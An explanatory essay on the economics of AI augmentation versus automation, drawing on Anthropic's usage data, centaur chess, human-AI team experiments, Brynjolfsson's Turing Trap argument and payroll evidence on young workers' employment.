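# Augmentation versus automation: AI that assists workers and AI that replaces them

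## What augmentation and automation mean, and how they are told apart

Economists who study technology and work distinguish automation, in which a machine does a task that a worker did before, from augmentation, in which a machine extends what a worker can do and the worker stays part of production. A self-service checkout automates ringing up groceries, while a bulldozer augments its driver. The line is harder to draw with AI, because the same language model can help a copywriter or write the copy alone.

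Augmentation roughly corresponds to the older economic term "complement", and automation to "substitute". An input to production is a complement to human labour if it makes that labour more valuable, and a substitute if it can take labour's place.

People use the word "augmentation" in a strict sense and a loose one. The strict sense comes from the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson, whose paper *The Turing Trap* (2022) describes AI that augments as "enabling people to do things they never could before". An X-ray machine augments doctors in this sense, since no doctor could see through skin without one. In the looser, everyday sense, a machine augments people if it helps them do the same work faster or better. Much of the evidence on AI at work concerns this second kind of gain. For example, Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, cite a call-centre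 study, co-written by Brynjolfsson, in which agents given AI-generated scripts resolved 14% more calls per hour. The difference matters for employment because a new ability can create work that nobody did before, whereas when people do existing work faster, the effect on jobs depends partly on how much more of the product customers want.

### Complements and substitutes as a matter of degree

Steele and Cruz put the relation between technology and labour into a standard formula. An occupation's output Y depends on technology A and human skill H:

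Y = [αA^ρ + (1 − α)H^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here α is the weight of technology in production, and ρ, which must be below 1, determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). In this model, technology and people are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

In one example, an office uses 10 units of software and 10 of analysts' time, equally weighted, and produces 10 reports. The software then becomes twice as effective. Output rises to 13.3 reports with ρ = −1 (σ = 0.5), because the analysts' fixed hours limit it, and to 14.8 with ρ = 0.8 (σ = 5).

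If each input earns what its last unit adds to output, the formula also gives the analysts' share of the proceeds. That share starts at a half, then rises to two-thirds when ρ = −1 or falls to about 36% when ρ = 0.8. In both cases an extra hour of analysis adds more to output than before, 78% more in the first and 8% more in the second. So even a technology that economists would class as a substitute can make workers somewhat more productive while reducing their share of the proceeds.

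### Tasks, jobs and the labour market

Arguments about automation get confused when one side means a task and the other means a job. A task is one piece of work, and a job is the set of tasks that one person does. Radiology is the usual example. Ten years ago the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a conference that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) reports that AI did enter the field, with the American College of Radiology listing more than 500 imaging products that US regulators have cleared. Radiologists are nevertheless scarcer than before, partly because the population is ageing.

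Besides reading scans, radiologists have twenty-six other tasks by Brynjolfsson's count from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. These include comforting a worried patient and agreeing on a care plan with other doctors. He and two colleagues also examined 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task. That finding is older than today's language models, so it is weak evidence about what AI can do now, but it is still true that automating one task in a job does not automate the whole job.

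Automating some of the tasks in a job can even raise the pay of the person who does the rest. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026), a report from the company that makes the Claude models, cites an argument for this by Gans and Goldfarb. The tasks that AI cannot do become the bottleneck, and they become more valuable as the other tasks speed up. The argument holds only until AI can do the whole job.

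The effect of automation on workers also depends on which tasks are automated. Autor and Thompson, whose work Steele and Cruz summarise, find that automating the expert tasks in an occupation opens it to more people and lowers its wage, while automating the inexpert tasks opens it to fewer people and raises its wage. Satellite navigation, for example, automated the expert task of finding a route. Newcomers could then drive for Uber without knowing the city, which was good for them and less good for drivers who had spent years learning the streets. Steele and Cruz cite Agrawal and colleagues for the point that the same technology can automate one worker's task and augment another worker.

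The labour market is the third level, and here the answer depends on customers as well as on the machine.

### How the same tool can cut or create jobs

Suppose 100 workers make a product, and labour is the only cost. A free tool then doubles each worker's daily output, while wages stay the same. Each unit now costs half as much to make, and competition between firms halves the price too.

The increase in sales then depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. If e is constant, sales vary with the price raised to the power −e, so halving the price multiplies sales by 2^e. Since each worker now produces twice as much, the number of workers is multiplied by 2^e/2.

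If e = 0.5, as it might be for something people need in fairly fixed amounts, sales rise by 41%, about 71 workers can produce enough to meet demand, and 29% of the jobs disappear. If e = 1, sales double and all 100 workers keep their jobs. If e = 2, sales quadruple and the industry employs 200 people.

The same tool assists workers in the same way in all three cases, so someone who observed only the workers using it would call each case augmentation.

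These results also depend on competition forcing firms to cut prices. If firms kept the old price, sales would not change and 50 workers would be enough, whatever the elasticity. The calculation also covers only one industry. At e = 0.5, customers spend 29% less on the product and can spend that money elsewhere, which creates work in other trades, though the people who lost their jobs may not be able to do it.

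In a historical case described by Brynjolfsson, jet engines greatly increased the passenger miles a pilot could fly in an hour. Airlines would have needed fewer pilots if the number of travellers had stayed fixed, but demand for air travel grew so much that they employed more. Air travel behaved as though e in the example were above 1, although the comparison is loose because jets also made journeys shorter, so passengers were buying a better product as well as more of it. Brynjolfsson cautions that the pattern may not repeat with newer technologies.

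The idea goes back to the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that using a fuel more efficiently can increase the total amount people burn. Steele and Cruz note that it carries over to labour only if demand is sensitive to price and human skill remains a necessary complement to what the machine does. Jets met both conditions, since every additional plane needed a crew. A self-flying plane would fail the second, however many people wanted to travel.

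### Sorting AI use from chat logs

One way to tell augmentation from automation is to judge each task in advance. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) used a language model to classify 18,797 tasks in each of 124 economies. A task counted as exposed if the model judged that current technology could take over a meaningful share of its labour. The model then classified whether the technology would replace workers or assist them. For roughly 45% to 55% of the exposed tasks, it judged both feasible, with neither clearly predominant. The same task also got different labels in different countries. These labels are a model's judgements rather than observations of workplaces, but they suggest that whether about half of the exposed work is automated or augmented depends on what employers choose.

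The other way is to look at how people use AI. The best-known attempt is Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on the use of Claude. It builds on *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), which matched millions of conversations to the tasks in O*NET. Claude reads anonymised transcripts and assigns each to one of five patterns of interaction, which Anthropic groups into augmentation and automation. On the Index's web page, Anthropic describes the distinction as whether people "prefer to collaborate with, or delegate to, Claude".

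The table shows the five patterns. Its last column gives figures for the United Arab Emirates in February 2026, from the public dataset that continues the work of Handa and colleagues.

| Pattern | What happens | Anthropic's group | Share, UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | The user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth | Automation | 32.6% |
| Feedback loop | Claude does the task and the user sends back short corrections | Automation | 9.3% |
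| Task iteration | User and Claude work through successive versions together | Augmentation | 31.6% |
| Learning | The user asks for an explanation | Augmentation | 19.2% |
| Validation | The user asks for feedback on their own work | Augmentation | 4.2% |

The worldwide balance on Claude.ai, the chat service, has moved back and forth. Anthropic put augmentation at 56% and automation at 41% in January 2025. By August automation was ahead, at about 49% to 47%, and in November augmentation led again, by 52% to 45%. A few per cent of conversations fit no pattern. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a further slight rise in augmentation for February 2026, to 53% according to the trade publication PPC Land.

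In September 2025 Anthropic classed as automation 77% of the use of Claude by businesses that build it into their own software through an API. The share had dropped sharply by February 2026, but not necessarily because companies had brought people back into the work. PPC Land attributes the drop to a change in how workflows are classified. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, splits one piece of work into many small API calls, and each call gets its own label.

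The chat figures depend heavily on where the line between augmentation and automation is drawn. *The AI Skills Shift* (Jadhav and Danve, 2026) used Anthropic's data and found a much higher share of augmentation, 78.7% to 21.3% automation. It counted only directive use as automation and classed feedback loops, 32.5% of the total, as augmentation. Anthropic classes feedback loops as automation, which would change the split to 46.2% augmentation and 53.8% automation.

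The underlying error may be simpler, a swap of the labels for feedback loops and task iteration. Jadhav and Danve describe feedback loops as people iteratively refining what the AI produces, which sounds like Anthropic's task iteration. The UAE figures suggest that the size of the category also fits task iteration better. If the labels were swapped, the real feedback loops are in the 16.3% of use that the paper does not itemise, and the automation share is between 21.3% and 37.6%. The 78.7% figure is not safe to quote whether or not the labels were swapped.

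Even when a conversation is labelled correctly, the difference between augmentation and automation can be small. Anthropic's June report (2026) gives the example of a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. This is classed as a feedback loop, a form of automation, though many people would call it working on a draft together. The label can also depend on which product a person uses. In the same report, the median chat conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post contained a single human prompt. A writer who switched from chat to Claude Code would move from augmentation towards automation in the statistics while holding the same job and publishing the same kind of post.

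The people who delegate the most to AI do not seem to feel that they are being replaced. Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to their logs and found that those with the most automated use were the most optimistic about AI's effect on their pay and job security over the next year. The sample leans heavily towards programmers and managers and leaves out infrequent users. Still, the result fits the idea that a worker's decision to delegate a task is separate from an employer's decision to cut a job.

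A chat log shows how a worker uses AI, but not whether the employer then needs fewer people, because it doesn't record prices, sales or headcount. A programmer who spends all day refining code with Claude counts towards augmentation, even if the firm therefore never hires a second programmer. Use can also count as automation without replacing anyone, since a fully automated translation service may handle documents that nobody would have paid a person to translate.

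Learning about employers requires studying them directly. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), researchers interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude, who reported few layoffs but reduced hiring. Some economists also see this pattern in payroll records for young workers. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found both effects within one company. The same employees produced more as they took up new AI tools, while junior technical positions made up a smaller share of its hiring.

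## Centaurs: when a human and a machine together beat the machine alone

Chat logs show people working with AI, but not whether the work would be worse without the people. Chess offers a direct test, because teams of a human and a computer, called centaurs, can play against computers alone. For some years, centaurs beat the best computers.

### Kasparov's experiments

Garry Kasparov was world champion when he lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997. In June 1998, in León, Spain, he played six games against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov, with each player using a PC running a chess program of his choice. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, recalls that the programs guarded against tactical blunders, so the players could concentrate on strategy.

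A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in fast games without computers. With computers they drew 3–3, and Kasparov concluded that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculation. Six games are not many, but a similar levelling occurs in ordinary work. Garicano (2025) notes in *The Economics of Superabundant AI* that the less experienced and lower-skilled agents in the call-centre study described earlier gained the most from AI help.

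Both players at León had a computer, so the match couldn't show whether a centaur was stronger than a computer alone. A 2005 "freestyle" tournament on the Playchess website could, because it allowed any mixture of humans and machines. Two versions of Hydra, a purpose-built chess supercomputer, entered, and ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that both went out early. One program running without human help got further, but a grandmaster with a weaker machine then "completely outclassed" it, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*.

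The winners were two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who played as "ZackS" and used three ordinary computers. In the final they beat a grandmaster, who also had computers and a strong human partner, by 2.5 points to 1.5. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) put some of their opponents 1,000 points above them on the Elo scale of chess strength. Without computers, a player that far behind would expect to score about one point in 300 games.

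Kasparov concluded that weak players with a machine and a better process had beaten both a strong computer alone and strong players who had machines but a worse process. People have quoted this conclusion ever since.

### What the human contributed

The amateurs described their process in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually started with three candidate moves or fewer, from their own experience or the programs' consensus. Each man analysed different continuations, and when one of them found something strong, they compared how several programs judged it. They knew which kinds of position each program tended to misjudge. They also knew about the "horizon effect", in which a program stops searching a few moves too soon and misses what comes next, and they could push the search past that point.

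Their third game in the final shows how this worked. Stephen had tested the opening in hundreds of practice games on the server, and he played a pawn move he had found in a correspondence game a few months before. Later the pair rejected the move that almost every engine ranked first. They chose a queen move that would make it awkward for their opponent to advance his central pawns, and they won.

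But one tournament is weak evidence for a general law about process, and the method didn't keep winning. In the qualifying stage of the sixth tournament in the same series, in June 2007, an entrant called ZackS came 54th out of 112. The program Rybka came first, running on 32 processors with nobody choosing its moves. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that about half the entrants let their engines play automatically, and that five of the ten finalists were engine-only. Teams with a human therefore had no visible advantage in qualifying, although the entrants' hardware varied a great deal. The final, however, went to a centaur, Vasik Rajlich, who wrote Rybka.

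### Regan's comparison

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, made a much larger comparison. Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013) covers 850 performances from the freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008, and sets them against 849 by computers playing alone in the same years. He had a later engine, Stockfish 4, examine the moves and used three measures of quality:

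- how often a player chose the same move as Stockfish;
- the average error, meaning how much worse the chosen moves were than Stockfish's preferred ones;
- the same error, scaled to allow for the larger mistakes that players make when one side is already ahead.

On the first measure, the freestyle entrants had 85 of the top 100 performances, when two equally good groups would have had about 50 each. On both measures of error, the freestyle entrants did slightly worse than the other group.

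The error measures are the better guide to strength, because a player can choose a different move from Stockfish's first choice and lose almost nothing. A team that compares several programs and plays the move they agree on may also match another program unusually often without playing any better. However, the engines that dominated the error rankings had more thinking time. They had two hours for the first 40 moves, while freestyle players had between 60 and 90 minutes, plus a few seconds per move.

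Regan's freestyle group also included entrants that weren't centaurs, because he used the whole series and by 2007 many entrants were engines running unattended. His data are good evidence that freestyle entrants chose moves differently from the computers in other events, but weak evidence about how much the humans added. He also measured moves rather than results, so we can't infer from the study who would have won.

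### How long the advantage lasted

The economist Tyler Cowen used the centaur as a model for future work in his book *Average Is Over* (2013). The pseudonymous writer Gwern attacked this idea in a 2018 Reddit comment, which avturchin (2018) reposted as *Gwern about centaurs*. Gwern argued that chess engines were always going to improve, so the human partner was bound to become a liability. Gwern estimated that the centaur era lasted "barely a decade" in chess and at most a year in Go, and thought it would have been even shorter if anyone had researched computer chess seriously after Deep Blue.

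In a 2017 freestyle chess event, twelve years after the amateurs' win, an engine came first and the best centaur came third.

One reader objected that chess and Go are closed games, in which the options are limited and both players can see everything, so they tell us little about most human work. Gwern replied that Cowen and Kasparov should then not have generalised from chess when they liked the result. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it doesn't answer the objection, because if chess is a poor guide to other work, pessimists can't generalise from it either.

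In other work, as in chess, a human partner probably helps for as long as the machine makes mistakes that the human can recognise. How long that lasts should differ between fields. The rules of chess define winning, but in most jobs someone has to decide what a good result would be, and that person often knows things about a client or a building that nobody has written down.

Even in chess, humans still have a small role. Friedel (2026), in *Kasparov on machine intelligence*, says that engines now play at about 3,600 Elo and that the world champion, given unlimited time, could hope for one draw in ten games against one. But in correspondence chess, where players may use engines and take days over a move, some people still try to direct the machines.

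Jon Edwards won the 32nd world correspondence chess championship in 2022. His best example of human input is a bishop move he played in 2017 that appeared to lose a piece. Edwards (2023) explains in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* that engines did not recommend the move even after days of analysis, but evaluated the position as winning when he started them four moves later.

Edwards is less hopeful about newer engines that use neural networks. His *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) suggests that the main hope left for humans may be slow manoeuvring over dozens of moves in positions with locked pawns. He tried this in the championship final and drew the game. He won the title with two wins and fourteen draws. According to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), one win came from an opponent's clerical error and the other came against a player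 who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. Excluding that player's games, the magazine counted one ordinary win in the remaining 120.

So many draws leave little room for anyone, human or machine, to show an advantage. The championship also had no official engine-only entrant to compare the humans with. Edwards says that a laptop running Stockfish would not be enough to draw with the top players, but that difference would reflect time and hardware as well as human judgement.

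### Testing centaurs outside chess

A human-machine team counts as a successful centaur only if it beats both the human alone and the machine alone. Many studies of AI at work compare the team only with the human alone.

A simple calculation shows why the first test gets harder as machines improve. Suppose a machine answers a share *a* of questions correctly and a person reviews every answer. The person corrects a share *r* of the machine's wrong answers, but also spoils a share *s* of its right ones. The team's accuracy is then:

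a(1 − s) + (1 − a)r

If a human reviewer fixes half of a machine's errors but spoils 5% of its right answers, a machine that is right 70% of the time becomes part of a team that is right 81.5% of the time. With a machine that is right 90% of the time, the team reaches only 90.5%. With one that is right 99% of the time, the same reviewer lowers accuracy to under 95%, because there are few errors left to fix and the reviewer still spoils 5% of the right answers.

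Experiments show a similar pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured humans alone, AI alone and the two together. The teams scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than humans alone, but 0.23 lower than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. Where humans were better than the AI, teams scored 0.46 higher than the humans alone, but where the AI was better, teams scored 0.54 lower than the AI alone. Teams did worse at choosing between options than at creative tasks such as writing, though few experiments covered creative work.

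Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so the AI in them is far weaker than today's. With better AI, adding a person should worsen results on more tasks, unless people have also become better at knowing when not to change the machine's answer.

A later experiment with an AI-only arm found an even larger gap. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong. When language models received the descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group that didn't use the models.

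The comparison somewhat favors the machine, because when working alone it received a complete written case, while the participants had to work out what to tell it. Real patients have the same difficulty, and removing the human from the team wouldn't solve it, since only the patient knows the symptoms.

The largest recent success for human-AI teams in medicine is a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, which Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Lancet*. Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% under the usual system of two radiologists without AI. This is strong evidence that radiologists with AI do better than radiologists without it, which is the comparison that matters to a hospital choosing between those two systems. But the trial had no AI-only arm, so it doesn't show whether the radiologists improved on what the AI would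 have found alone. Testing that on patients would have meant leaving some women's scans unread by any doctor.

### When keeping the human is cheaper

In earlier results from the Swedish trial, the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. An employer may use a team of humans and machines for its accuracy, but may also keep one because it costs less than the alternatives, even if a machine could do the whole task.

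Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) model this point in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*. Making an AI system more accurate takes more data, computing power and training, and each further improvement costs more than the last. A firm should therefore stop improving the system when the next gain in accuracy would cost more than the labour it saves, and leave the rest of the work to people.

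Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a task costs a firm $100,000 a year in wages, and the yearly cost of the AI depends on how much of the task it takes over:

| Share done by AI | Cost of AI | Remaining wages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $4,000 | $50,000 | $54,000 |
| 80% | $16,000 | $20,000 | $36,000 |
| 90% | $36,000 | $10,000 | $46,000 |
| 99% | $396,000 | $1,000 | $397,000 |

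The firm does best by automating 80% of the work, although it could automate 99%. It still employs a human, but pays for only a fifth of the hours it paid for before.

Li and colleagues applied their model to 420 tasks that involve computer vision, such as visual inspection. They estimate that for firms building their own systems, it pays to automate work worth about 11% of the wages spent on these tasks, mostly through partial automation. They conclude that human-AI collaboration will often be the lasting outcome rather than a stage on the way to full automation.

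However, their own results on scale weaken that conclusion. If 100 firms shared the AI costs in the table equally, each would do best by having the AI do about 98% of the task. Li and colleagues likewise find that when one service supplies a whole economy, firms that adopt it usually automate the large majority of the task. General-purpose language models are already sold this way.

Garicano's chapter gives a different reason why people might stay in production. In his model, humans and AI systems both solve problems. If there are more valuable problems than computers to work on them, a person who is worse than the AI still has a job, because each problem that person solves frees computing time for another. If computing is abundant and the AI can work without people, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed. If computing is abundant but each task still needs a person, for judgement,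 accountability or a physical act, everyone works and wages become more equal.

Garicano places radiology in the last group because liability and the variety of real cases keep a person involved. He also argues that computing need not become abundant, because firms will keep creating new tasks for AI as long as the cost of specifying a task and checking the result is lower than the value of having AI attempt it. The argument is sound within the model, but it shows only that wages stay above zero. A worker whose value lies in saving computing time will earn less as computing gets cheaper.

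Programming may be the first large test of how long such a period lasts outside games. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said "We're already in our centaur phase for software" and cited chess as the precedent. Briefly's *Anthropic's CEO says we're in the 'centaur phase' of software engineering* quotes him as saying that demand for engineers may even rise during this phase, but that it "may be very brief". Anthropic sells programming tools, so Amodei has an interest in people believing that the tools will soon work as well without an engineer. The length of the phase could also depend on policy, and Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that people can prolong it.

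### Reverse centaurs

A human-machine team can last without being good for the person in it. On his blog, Pluralistic, the writer Cory Doctorow contrasts a centaur, a person whom a machine assists, with a "reverse centaur", a person who serves as a machine's assistant. The publisher's description of his book, which appears in Progressive Geographies' *Cory Doctorow, The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* (2026), gives as examples a driver who has to deliver all day without stopping and a programmer who has to review impossible amounts of AI-written code.

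The two kinds of centaur differ in who sets the pace and who can refuse. Tests of accuracy don't distinguish them, because both consist of a human and a machine producing something together. Pace also affects how useful the human is. A programmer who may catch most of the errors in a page of code when given an hour will catch few when given a minute. An employer might still keep the rushed programmer, if only to have someone to hold responsible when the code fails.

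## The Turing Trap: the argument against building AI to imitate people

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing machine intelligence by whether a machine could imitate a person so well that a questioner couldn't tell their answers apart. Brynjolfsson thinks researchers and companies have treated imitation as the goal ever since, and that they are wrong to do so. He warns in *The Turing Trap* that pursuing it could leave the people AI replaces in a lasting state where they "have no way to improve their outcomes".

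His argument has four premises:

1. A machine that copies human abilities becomes a substitute for the people who have them.
2. People whom a machine can replace lose economic bargaining power, and then political power.
3. Augmentation creates more value than automation.
4. Technologists, businesses and policymakers nevertheless have too strong an incentive to automate.

If all four are true, society would gain by favouring augmentation, but the market won't do so on its own. Brynjolfsson therefore wants to change the incentives rather than slow the technology down.

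### When a machine copies a scarce skill

AI that copies a skill can hurt the people who have it and still help other workers. *The Turing Transformation* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2023) makes this argument in reply to Brynjolfsson, using a simple model of a job with two tasks, only one of which needs a rare skill.

Suppose 100 workers have the skill, and each produces $100 of output a day by doing both tasks. Another 200 workers lack it and earn $60 a day elsewhere. If an AI system takes over the skilled task, all 300 can spend the whole day on the other one. Each now produces $120 a day, and the AI costs $30 a day per worker. If firms compete for workers, pay settles at the remaining $90. The skilled workers, who could earn up to $100 before, lose up to $10 a day, while the others gain $30.

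Agrawal and colleagues call this a Turing Transformation. One of their examples is satellite navigation, which opened up taxi work. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and by 2023 more than ten times as many people drove for Uber. The same could happen in medicine, where an AI system that diagnoses illness would compete with the central skill of 760,000 American physicians and surgeons but could let three million registered nurses take on more of the work.

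Agrawal and colleagues also describe cases in which augmentation increased inequality. Computers and the internet were augmentation in Brynjolfsson's strict sense, yet they mostly raised the earnings of well-educated people, and computers displaced many clerks and bookkeepers. They conclude that the effect on inequality depends mainly on whose skills a technology copies and whose it complements.

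The example generously assumes that daily output can rise from $10,000 to $36,000 without lowering the price, which is unlikely for most products. It also assumes that the AI stays cheap. If a single supplier doubled its charge to $60 per worker, everyone's pay would fall to $60. The supplier would take the whole gain, and the skilled workers would earn 40% less than at the start. Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether the owners of AI will have that much market power.

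The model also requires a second task that the AI cannot do. The reply is therefore convincing when AI copies one skill at a time, but much less convincing when it copies most skills at once.

### Who owns the knowledge

The supplier's power to raise its price is close to Brynjolfsson's main concern, which is who controls the things that production depends on. For most of history, he argues, useful knowledge was in people's heads. Nobody could hold more than a fraction of what even a medium-sized business needed, so the knowledge and the power that came with it stayed spread out. An employer can't buy what a worker knows and keep it when the worker leaves, but it can own software that contains the same knowledge.

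He supports this with incomplete contracts theory, a branch of economics that starts from the fact that no contract can cover everything that might happen. When something unforeseen comes up, whoever controls an asset that the other parties need can ask for more money or a say in the decision.

Suppose a technician and a factory together earn $300,000 a year. The factory would earn $100,000 without her, and she could earn $60,000 elsewhere. Working together adds $140,000, and if they split that evenly, she gets $130,000. The factory then trains software on her records and could now earn $220,000 without her. Working together now adds only $20,000, so her pay falls to $70,000, although she does the same work as well as before. In Agrawal and colleagues' model, the threat of adopting AI can likewise weaken skilled workers' position, even if the firm never adopts it.

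Brynjolfsson accepts that a government could redistribute the income from a fully automated economy, but he thinks that people who were no longer needed for production would struggle to defend the arrangement. He cites free trade as a precedent. Economists proposed that the winners should compensate the losers, but in his account the winners gained power and broke the bargain.

The step from economic to political power is the least developed part of the essay. Retirees produce little for the market, yet in many democracies they keep their pensions, partly because they vote. But today's workers expect to draw pensions too, so retirees have allies whom a mostly jobless population would lack. Drago and Laine defend the same step by comparing AI with oil wealth.

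### What payroll records show

Brynjolfsson has since looked for early economic effects in payroll data. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, first released in August 2025 and later revised, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American firms. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, which had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how far language models could take over their tasks, and compared employment in each group by age.

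Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). This gap was 15% in the July 2025 data. It opened because firms hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more.

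Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and the study found no sign of economy-wide displacement. Employment grew by about 6% across the whole sample and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues separated automation from augmentation using Anthropic's labels for conversations with Claude. The declines in employment were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher in automating use. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use AI as a complement. More complementary use was associated with about 2 percentage points more growth among workers aged 41 to 49, but with no clear change among the youngest.

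This is what the first premise predicts, although chat labels are only a rough guide to whether firms are replacing anyone.

The study also found that young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, which can be written down and taught from textbooks. Experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice. This fits Brynjolfsson's distinction between knowledge that a company can own and knowledge that stays with the worker. The result for codified knowledge is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for how many graduates work in each occupation, but the result for tacit knowledge holds up.

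The evidence on pay fits his argument less well. If workers in exposed occupations were losing bargaining power, their pay should fall behind, as the technician's did, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay. People who stayed in exposed jobs got somewhat smaller rises, but so did older workers. Wages may simply adjust slowly, and base pay leaves out bonuses and shares, which matter most in the well-paid occupations that are most exposed. So far, though, the harm seems to have fallen mainly on people who were never hired, rather than on those who already had jobs.

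It is also uncertain how much of the gap AI has caused, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues make no causal claim. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms or allow for remote work and for exposure to interest rates. Three other problems are harder to dismiss:

- **Education.** Between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, the difference in young people's employment growth is 18 percentage points. It shrinks to 9 when the comparison allows for the share of graduates. Education could be a rival explanation, since the pandemic disrupted schooling, or it could be how AI has its effect, since language models are good at what people learn from textbooks.
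- **Earlier trends.** Exposed occupations boomed relative to others early in the pandemic, then lost ground before ChatGPT existed. By November 2022 they were roughly back at their earlier relative position, so a simple return to normal doesn't explain the later decline.
- **The sample.** ADP's clients are not typical of American employers. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was about 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in a large national survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources do agree closely for professional, information and financial services.

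Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add in their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, that estimates accounting for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method.

There is fairly strong evidence that young people are struggling to enter white-collar occupations exposed to AI, but weaker evidence that AI is the main reason. The study measures employment and base pay, not political power, so this evidence doesn't bear on the political half of Brynjolfsson's premise.

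### Daedalus and the value of new work

Brynjolfsson's claim that augmentation creates more value rests largely on a thought experiment. In it, Daedalus, the craftsman of Greek legend, builds machines 3,500 years ago that do all the work of his fellow Greeks. They herd the sheep, make the pots, weave the tunics, mend the carts and chant for the sick. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure but been much poorer and less healthy than we are, because most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services. Brynjolfsson adds that 60% of people now work in occupations that didn't exist in 1940.

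Brynjolfsson's modern example is bookselling. If Jeff Bezos had put robot cashiers in existing bookshops, he would have cut costs a little. Amazon instead combined people and machines in a new kind of shop, with a far larger selection and reviews from other readers. He sees "far more opportunity in augmenting humans to do new tasks" than in automating what they already do.

The Daedalus example works because the list of tasks is fixed. His machines can make pots, but they can't invent anything. The example shows that new goods are worth more than cheaper versions of old ones, but not that people have to help produce the new goods. If the machines could also do research, they might discover antibiotics and run the factories that make them, and living standards could rise above ours with nobody working.

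This creates a difficulty for the whole argument. If AI can copy only the tasks that people do now, automation yields less than augmentation, but people can also move into new work, as they did after 1940, and are less likely to end up in the trap. If AI can learn new tasks as quickly as people can, the trap is a serious danger, but we no longer have reason to expect automation to create less value than augmentation. The argument for keeping people in production then has to rest on who holds power, and society might have to give up some output to keep them there.

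The payroll study states the condition more carefully than the essay does. Brynjolfsson and colleagues write in the study that complementarity is strongest when technology creates new products and tasks in which people have a comparative advantage. People have a comparative advantage in a task if they are the cheaper choice once we count the value of what else the machines could be doing. Their data can't show how often AI creates such products and tasks, because the labels mostly describe how people use AI for existing tasks.

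### Incentives and taxes

According to Brynjolfsson, companies don't already prefer augmentation, even if it is worth more, because researchers and managers both find automation easier. A researcher copying a human skill has a clear target and knows it is possible, since people can already do it. A manager who replaces a person with a machine doesn't have to redesign the business and can easily measure the saving. Labour is also the largest cost in almost every company's budget, and many investors like businesses that can grow without hiring.

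Cutting costs is often good for everyone, so this incentive is excessive only if employers ignore harm to other people. Brynjolfsson's main example is the damage that job losses do to families and communities, including addiction and crime. He also points out that companies train too few workers because a competitor may hire the workers they train.

Policymakers add to the problem through taxes. Brynjolfsson imagines two ventures that each use AI to make $1 billion in profit, one with a thousand employees and the other with none. The government may collect the same corporate tax from both, but only the first also brings in payroll taxes and taxes on wages. The example shows what the government loses from automation better than it shows why an owner would choose to automate, since both owners make the same profit.

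He also compares tax rates. In 2021 the top US federal rate was 37% on income from work and 20% on long-term capital gains, so a top earner kept $63 of an extra $100 in salary but $80 of an extra $100 in long-term gains.

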